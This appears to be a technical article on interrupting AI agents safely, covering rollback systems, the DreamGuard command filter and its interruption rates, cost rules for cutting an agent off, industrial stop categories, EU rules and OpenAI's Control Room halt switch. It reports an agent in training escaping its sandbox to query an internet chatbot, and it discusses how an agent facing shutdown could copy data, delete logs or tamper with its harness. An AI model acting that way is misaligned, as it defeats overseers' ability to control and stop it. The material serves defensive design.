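These systems rely on labels that people write. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email the wrong class, Atomix released 300 of the 500 it should have held. In a separate test of labelling mistakes, a wrong class let 17 of 200 irreversible effects escape. Naming too narrow a resource led to 66 conflicts in 200 runs, because Atomix didn't detect that two agents were changing the same thing.

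The researchers reply that mistakenly naming too broad a resource is harmless because it only makes agents wait. They consider the other labels the operator's responsibility, and plan to build a tool that looks for errors. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier has a better default. It treats an unknown tool as irreversible, so a forgotten label delays an action instead of letting it through.

An agent can't safely rely on the hints that tools provide about themselves. Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own labels for 481 tools and found that the two differed for 118. In 20 cases, the hints would have let an agent act without asking when the researchers' labels required approval.

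Atomix and Cordon control only the calls that pass through them, so labels don't help when a call bypasses the system. Cordon blocks or records tools whose effects it can't observe, but an agent with an unrestricted shell could still send an email without going through either system.

### What a rollback can't bring back

Compensation can't undo a change for people who have already seen it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a software release, which stays public after the developer has reverted the file behind it. Atomix has this weakness for all effects that it carries out immediately. Mohammadi and colleagues accept the weakness so that Atomix can work with existing services. When Atomix can't undo an effect cleanly, it reports what remains to the operator. That report was correct in every trial, with 600 trials at each of three failure rates for compensations.

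A rollback can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the agent's starting version. This erased the later edit in all eight cases. Merging the versions saved the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. For the clean-up, this means putting back only the deleted rows, because restoring the whole sessions table from a snapshot would sign out everyone who had signed in since the snapshot was taken.

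According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a complete rollback also removes or marks the cancelled steps in the agent's session history and undoes unfinished writes to its long-term memory. If the harness restores the 310 rows but the history still records a successful deletion, the next model will treat the work as done.

### Locks, and services that can't wait

Holding work back makes others wait. An agent that keeps a database transaction open while it thinks holds its locks for minutes, whereas an ordinary program holds them for milliseconds. This hardly matters for the clean-up, since the locks cover only expired sessions, but a change to the table's structure could block every customer.

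Atomix reduces the problem by tracking each resource separately. In a test with 64 agents working on unrelated resources, tasks waited an average of 2.4 seconds with a single shared lock and did not wait at all with Atomix. But agents that need the same resource still have to queue. If a filter stops one of them and nobody aborts its transaction, the frontier does not advance and the others keep waiting. The researchers leave this to the operator, who should set a timeout.

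Many services also have no built-in way for a harness to hold or undo a call. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. A gate like Atomix's can delay a call without the service's support, but not if the agent needs the real result to continue. For example, an agent that has to quote a payment's confirmation number can't write its next message until the payment goes through.

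A transaction with two held effects, such as a payment and an email, creates a further problem. Atomix has to release them one after the other, and the second may fail after the first has gone out. To ensure that either both effects happen or neither does, both services would have to guarantee in advance that they will carry out the action, then wait for a final signal. Ordinary mail servers and most web services don't offer this, and Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no system outside the services can solve the problem. Atomix retries a few times, then stops and records what went out and what didn't. A developer can avoid the problem by allowing only one held effect per transaction.

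## When and how should a filter stop an agent?

How much a retry or rollback has to repair depends on when the filter stops the agent and what the harness does next. Suppose the filter fires when the agent in the session clean-up has already paused the security job and is writing the deletion command. Developers can choose among five designs.

| Design | Delay | Harm prevented | Partial state left |
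|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the text at once | A few tokens after the trigger | All later commands, and the current one if the harness rejects fragments | Unfinished steps, and possibly the effects of a fragment |
| Hold each command until a check has passed it whole | Milliseconds to several seconds on every command | The flagged command and all later ones | Unfinished steps |
| Let the current step finish, then stop | As long as the step takes | Later steps only | Unfinished steps |
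| Hand over to a fallback model | Usually a few seconds | Whatever the second model declines to do | Little if the second model knows what the first one did, otherwise missing or repeated steps |
| Run a shutdown routine prepared in advance | As long as the routine takes | All later commands from the agent | Only what the routine doesn't cover |

Cutting off an agent's text is the fastest way to stop it, but this only blocks commands that the harness hasn't sent yet. In *The Streaming Response That Committed Before the User Said Yes*, Pan describes a user who presses the stop button half a second too late. The agent has already sent an email, filed a ticket and started a software release, and the button stops further text without undoing those actions.

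Letting the current step finish works well if that step reverses a temporary change, such as by resuming the security job. If the step is the deletion, this gives the worst result of the five, because the rows are gone, the job is still off, and the filter has prevented only an email.

A fallback model can finish a legitimate task that the other four designs would abandon. But it needs an accurate record of the first model's actions, and if the filter was right to stop the first model, the fallback will cause the same harm later by finishing the task.

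A shutdown routine is a short list of commands that the developer writes before the task starts and the harness runs after a stop. For the clean-up, it could be "if this agent paused the security job, resume it and alert the person on duty". This is the only design that reliably repairs what the earlier steps left behind. It also works well with holding commands until they are checked, since the check keeps the flagged command from running and the routine repairs the effects of the steps before it.

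### Checking a whole command before it runs

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a filter that pauses each command and returns one of three decisions based on the task, the history of the run and the proposed action. PASS lets the action run and BLOCK prevents it. HOLD also interrupts the agent, but is meant for cases where the evidence is weak or has built up over several steps.

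The history matters because harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. In the researchers' example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they publish a confidential document.

DreamGuard summarises the run so far in a fixed-size set of numbers. From this summary and the proposed action, it predicts the next state and calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The first estimates whether the action would do immediate harm. The second estimates whether the run is heading towards harm, and DreamGuard averages it over recent steps because it is often weak and noisy. DreamGuard then combines both scores into an overall risk score. It blocks the action if the immediate score reaches one threshold. Otherwise, it holds the action if the overall risk score reaches a second threshold.

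The researchers set the second threshold using n runs known to be safe. They record the highest S in each run, sort these values from lowest to highest, and take the value at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the share of safe runs they are willing to interrupt. With 99 safe runs and α = 5%, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th-lowest maximum. This suits agents better than a false-alarm rate per response, because a rate that looks low for one response can interrupt most long tasks. Here α already covers the whole run. But the calculation holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

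Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, then used the same thresholds on three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs interrupted | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On AgentDojo, DreamGuard interrupted almost three in ten safe runs, which few companies would accept. The SafetyDrift result may rest on only 27 unsafe runs and 27 safe ones, since all the percentages in that part of the comparison match fractions of 27 (96.3% is 26 of 27, and 3.7% is 1 of 27). In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard had the best balance of safety (72.92%) and utility (90.38%) of the filters tested, but more than a quarter of the unsafe cases still got through.

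A check took 25 milliseconds on average, compared with about six seconds for GuardAgent, a filter that relies on a language model's reasoning. Over a task with twenty commands, the checks would take half a second in total, compared with about two minutes for GuardAgent. At that speed, developers have much less reason to run the check alongside the action to save time.

DreamGuard is less helpful with partial state. On SafetyDrift, it stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe runs, by an average of 3.63 steps (on ASSE-Security, it did so in only 34.8%). An early stop prevents more harm and often leaves less to undo, but it may also come just after a step that needed a later one to complete it. In the published procedure, the run ends at the first HOLD or BLOCK, and DreamGuard doesn't propose a safe alternative. If it holds the deletion in the session clean-up, no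 query is left half-finished, but somebody still has to turn the security job back on.

### When is a cut worth it?

A simple rule can weigh the harm a cut prevents against the mess it leaves. Let p be the probability that the filter is right, h the harm if it is right and the agent finishes, and c the cost of the partial state after a cut. Letting the agent finish costs p × h on average, and cutting costs c. The harness should therefore cut when

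p × h > c, or equivalently p > c / h.

With the invented values h = 1,000 and c = 150, the threshold is 0.15. If the filter has a 10% chance of being right, the average loss from letting the agent finish is 100, less than the 150 from a cut. At 30%, the average loss from letting it finish is 300, so the harness should cut.

The value of p depends on both the filter's accuracy and how rare harmful commands are. Suppose one command in a thousand is harmful, and the filter catches 80% of harmful commands and flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 commands, it flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 1,079 flagged commands, or about 7%, are harmful. That is below the threshold, so cutting them off would do more damage than it prevents.

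If the harm is much greater, the answer changes. With h = 100,000, the threshold is 0.0015 (0.15%), so a filter whose alarms are right 7% of the time should cut off the agent. An AI company can therefore have good reason to cut off anything that resembles help with a biological weapon, even though most alarms are false. The same policy is much harder to justify for routine database work.

The rule leaves out several things:

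- It assumes that a cut prevents all of the harm. If the cut prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 0.30.
- It ignores the value of the interrupted work. If stopping a legitimate task costs d, the threshold becomes (c + d) / (h + d). With d = 100, that is about 0.23.
- It treats c as the same whether the filter is right or wrong. But a paused security job costs more if the agent really is working for an intruder.
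- It offers only two choices, cutting or finishing, although the harness could also hold the command and ask a person.

Both h and c also change during a task. The next table applies the basic rule to the session clean-up, again with invented numbers. It assumes that the agent would otherwise carry out only the four steps.

| The filter fires | Harm still to come (h) | Cost of partial state (c) | Cut if p exceeds |
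|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| After the pause | 1,000 | 150 | 0.15 |
| After the deletion | 20 | 150 | Never |
| After the resumption | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |

After the deletion, a cut could prevent only the misleading email and would leave the security job off, so no value of p justifies it. In practice, an intruder's agent might take further actions after the email, so it is better to stop the agent and let the harness resume the job.

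Checking commands before they run brings c close to zero for the command itself, because a command blocked at that point has changed nothing. If no earlier command had a side effect, c is exactly zero and only the lost work counts. With d = 100, the threshold is then about 0.09. If earlier steps have already changed something, their share of c remains, and the shutdown routine has to reduce it. In the basic rule, a routine that resumes the security job might lower c from 150 to 10, which would lower the threshold from 0.15 to 0.01.

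A company that wants strict filters has a strong reason to prepare for clean stops, because it can make a filter more sensitive when false alarms do less damage.

### How machines stop

Engineers who build industrial machines have had to decide between fast and orderly stops for much longer. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the robot maker Universal Robots summarises in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*:

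- *Category 0:* the machine loses power immediately.
- *Category 1:* the machine comes to a controlled stop under power, and then loses power.
- *Category 2:* the machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

Each stop category has its own risks. In a category 0 stop, every robot joint brakes as hard as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In category 1, the arm stays on the path while it slows down. In category 2, a safety system has to monitor the arm to make sure it doesn't move again. Some machines also coast for a while after a stop, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while they do.

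Cutting off an agent's text resembles a category 0 stop. Category 1 corresponds to running a shutdown routine and then ending the session, and category 2 to an agent that keeps its conversation intact and waits for a person to decide. The comparison makes the cut look safer than it is, because a robot without power soon stops moving, whereas a database or mail server stays powered and continues executing whatever it has received.

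Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop when the robot exceeds a safety limit or when a safety-related part of the control system fails. A faulty controller can't be relied on to carry out an orderly stop. The same distinction can help with agents. A sound harness can stop the agent in an orderly way, but if the agent may have tampered with the harness, somebody should disconnect both.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires emergency stops to work as quickly as possible, but "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, an emergency stop must also trigger or allow protective movements. Machines are exempt if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The regulation also requires that nothing a machine is holding can fall, so a magnetic crane that dropped its load whenever it lost power would break the rules. The agent's paused security job similarly needs somebody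 to bring it to a safe state.

Several other requirements apply to agents almost directly. A stop must also shut down connected equipment that would be dangerous if left running, which for an agent means subagents and background programs. Releasing the emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one, and a harness that automatically repeats a request after a filter stops it breaks this requirement.

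The regulation also covers machines that sometimes have to run with a guard open or a protective device switched off. One condition is that dangerous functions work only while the operator keeps operating a control, so the machine stops if the operator lets go. The clean-up could use the same principle. The agent would request a two-minute pause instead of an indefinite one, and the security job would resume automatically unless the harness renewed the pause. A filter could then stop the agent at any point, and the job would be off for at most two minutes. The disadvantage is a false alarm if the deletion takes longer and the harness doesn't renew the pause.

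### When the safe action does harm

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the accident as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over. The woman was still underneath and was dragged about 20 feet. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after a similar accident.

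Pulling over is a reasonable rule because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another accident. It failed here because the software was wrong about what had just happened. A shutdown routine for an agent can fail for the same reason. If an administrator paused the security job for maintenance before the agent started, a routine that always resumes the job would interfere with the maintenance. If the deletion is still running in the database when the routine resumes the job, the job raises a false alarm.

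A routine should therefore check the current state before it changes anything, and undo only changes recorded in the log as this agent's. It also needs a fallback for when the check is inconclusive. After a collision, the safest default may be to stay put and call a person. For a security job that might not be running, doing nothing is not obviously safer, and sending an unneeded resume command would probably do less harm than leaving the job stopped. The developer has to choose the fallback separately for each step.

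### What the law and OpenAI's halt system cover

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it, for example by pressing a button, and that the system then halt "in a safe state", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. An abrupt cut that leaves a protection switched off would hardly meet this standard. But the Act doesn't define a safe state, and Article 14 covers interruptions by people, not by automatic filters.

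The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I. Annex III includes recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I includes machinery and medical devices, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. An agent that cleans up a sessions table would probably fall into neither category.

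The US debate has been about whether anyone can stop a model at all. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). In September, California's governor told state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Experts doubt that a switch would be enough, since large models run in many data centres built to survive single failures.

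OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central switch that the company has built for its own research. The system tracks every research job that requests output from a model, including agents in training and evaluation, and halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which denies the job's next request for output. The delay comes from cached permissions, and OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop. The company's public services have separate arrangements.

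The 35-second limit applies only to model output. After the halt, the agent can't write new commands, but a running query, a scheduled email or a background program can continue. If the refusal comes at the next request, as the Chinese report describes, a job will usually stop between two responses. That avoids most cut-off commands, but it can still stop an agent after the pause and before the resumption. In the invented log of the session clean-up, the deletion came four seconds after the pause. At that pace, an agent could run about eight more commands in the 35 seconds before the halt took effect.

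If Control Room fails, all the model output it controls stops. This makes sense for research, where jobs should run in sealed-off environments (sandboxes) with little to damage. In a company whose agents work on live systems, one fault in a central switch could interrupt hundreds of tasks at once and leave their changes half-finished.

Deciding to stop an agent can also take far longer than stopping it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its sandbox and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. Stan reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Allowing a few seconds for an orderly shutdown would have made no difference.

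### Does a grace period help a misbehaving agent?

Giving an agent time to stop in an orderly way also gives it time to do more harm. If it learns that it is about to lose access, it could copy data, start a background program or delete its log. An abrupt cut denies it that chance, which is a good reason to prefer one when deliberate misbehaviour is a concern.

But it is the harness that needs the time, not the agent. The filter can cut off the model immediately, and the harness can then carry out the shutdown without any output from the model. This works under a few conditions:

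- The developer writes the steps before the task begins, and the agent can't edit them.
- The harness first withdraws the agent's access, then runs the routine from a separate account.
- The routine gets no new permissions, and can do only what the developer allowed in advance.
- A deadline ends the routine even if some steps have failed.

Industrial robots work with such deadlines. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, an excerpt from the manual for an ABB robot controller, describes a category 1 stop, in which the motors brake the robot and the controller removes their power after about one second. Category 1 is the default setting.

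Meeting these conditions answers most of the objection for tasks with known steps, but less of it for other tasks. Agents often improvise, and developers can't prepare a routine for a step that nobody foresaw. Automatic expiry helps with pauses and temporary permissions, but not with a decrypted file on a shared disk.

Coding agents often run on the same computer as their harness and under the same user account. Such an agent could change the routine or the log well before the filter fires. The harness would then carry out the agent's instructions with the harness's own permissions, which is worse than simply cutting the agent off. If there are signs of tampering, the operator should remove the power, as Universal Robots does after a fault in the safety controls.

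Undoing a change can also cause harm. Suppose an agent has disabled a leaked password, and a filter then stops it because the conversation is full of security terms. A routine that restores every changed setting would make the leaked password valid again. Steps that turn a protection on are much safer to automate than steps that return the system to its earlier state.

Finally, an attacker who knows about the routine could trigger it by hiding text in a file the agent will read, where it sets off the filter. Every step in the routine should therefore be harmless whenever it runs, even if an attacker picks the moment. Resuming a security job meets this test, but restoring an old copy of a table usually doesn't.

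### A database, a robot and a payment

A **production database** is designed to survive an abrupt stop. PostgreSQL, for example, has three shutdown modes. Smart mode waits until all users have disconnected. Fast mode, the default in PostgreSQL's control program, rolls back unfinished transactions and disconnects everyone. Immediate mode kills the database's processes without clean-up, and the database repairs itself from its log at the next start. In all three modes, committed data survives and unfinished transactions never take effect.

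A harness gets similar protection if it checks each complete query, runs the agent's queries inside a transaction, and closes the connection when the filter fires. Canceling the current query isn't enough, because a filter on the model's output usually fires while the model is writing, when the database is idle and has no query to cancel. The transaction would stay open and keep its locks.

The shutdown routine then has to handle only changes made outside the transaction. In the clean-up, the only such change is to the security job, and a pause that expires automatically would handle that too. Because c is so low here, sensitive filters are well suited to databases.

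An **industrial machine** is different because the physical process continues when the model stops. If a filter cuts off the text of an agent that controls a robot arm, the arm will probably complete its last command, but the agent won't plan the next one. The harness should therefore respond to the filter's stop by sending a stop command to the machine's own controller, which has data on whether the arm is holding something and how quickly it can brake.

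A category 1 stop is a sensible default, as in ABB's controller, but category 2 is better if the arm has to keep holding a heavy part. The language model and its filter should not be part of the safety function. The Machinery Regulation requires that a lost network connection not lead to a hazardous situation, and a machine that meets this requirement should also tolerate an agent that suddenly stops sending commands. Under the regulation, emergency stops may back up other protection but never replace it, and a filter on an agent's text should be trusted no more than an emergency stop.

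An agent making a **payment** should do as little as possible before the payment is checked. Card payments already allow this, because a business can authorise a payment, which reserves the customer's money, and collect the money later in a separate step called capture. An agent could be allowed to authorise payments but not capture them. A filter or a person would check the amount and the recipient, and the harness would then capture the payment. If a filter stops the agent between the two steps, no money has moved, and the reservation expires after some days. The customer can't spend the reserved money until then, so the shutdown routine should cancel the reservation.

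Bank transfers often have no such middle state. The harness has to hold the complete transfer until the check is done, and it should never let a half-written one through, even if a parser can repair it into a valid command. If the transfer has already gone out when the filter fires, the harness has to find out the result before retrying.

When an agent is changing a patient's medication, stopping it partway may be more dangerous than letting it finish or never letting it start. Suppose the agent switches blood thinners by cancelling the first drug and then ordering the second. A stop between the two orders leaves the patient with neither drug. Holding each command for a check doesn't prevent this, because the cancellation passes on its own. The system should submit both orders together, so that a pharmacist or doctor can approve or reject the whole switch, and it should keep the first drug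 active until one of them decides.
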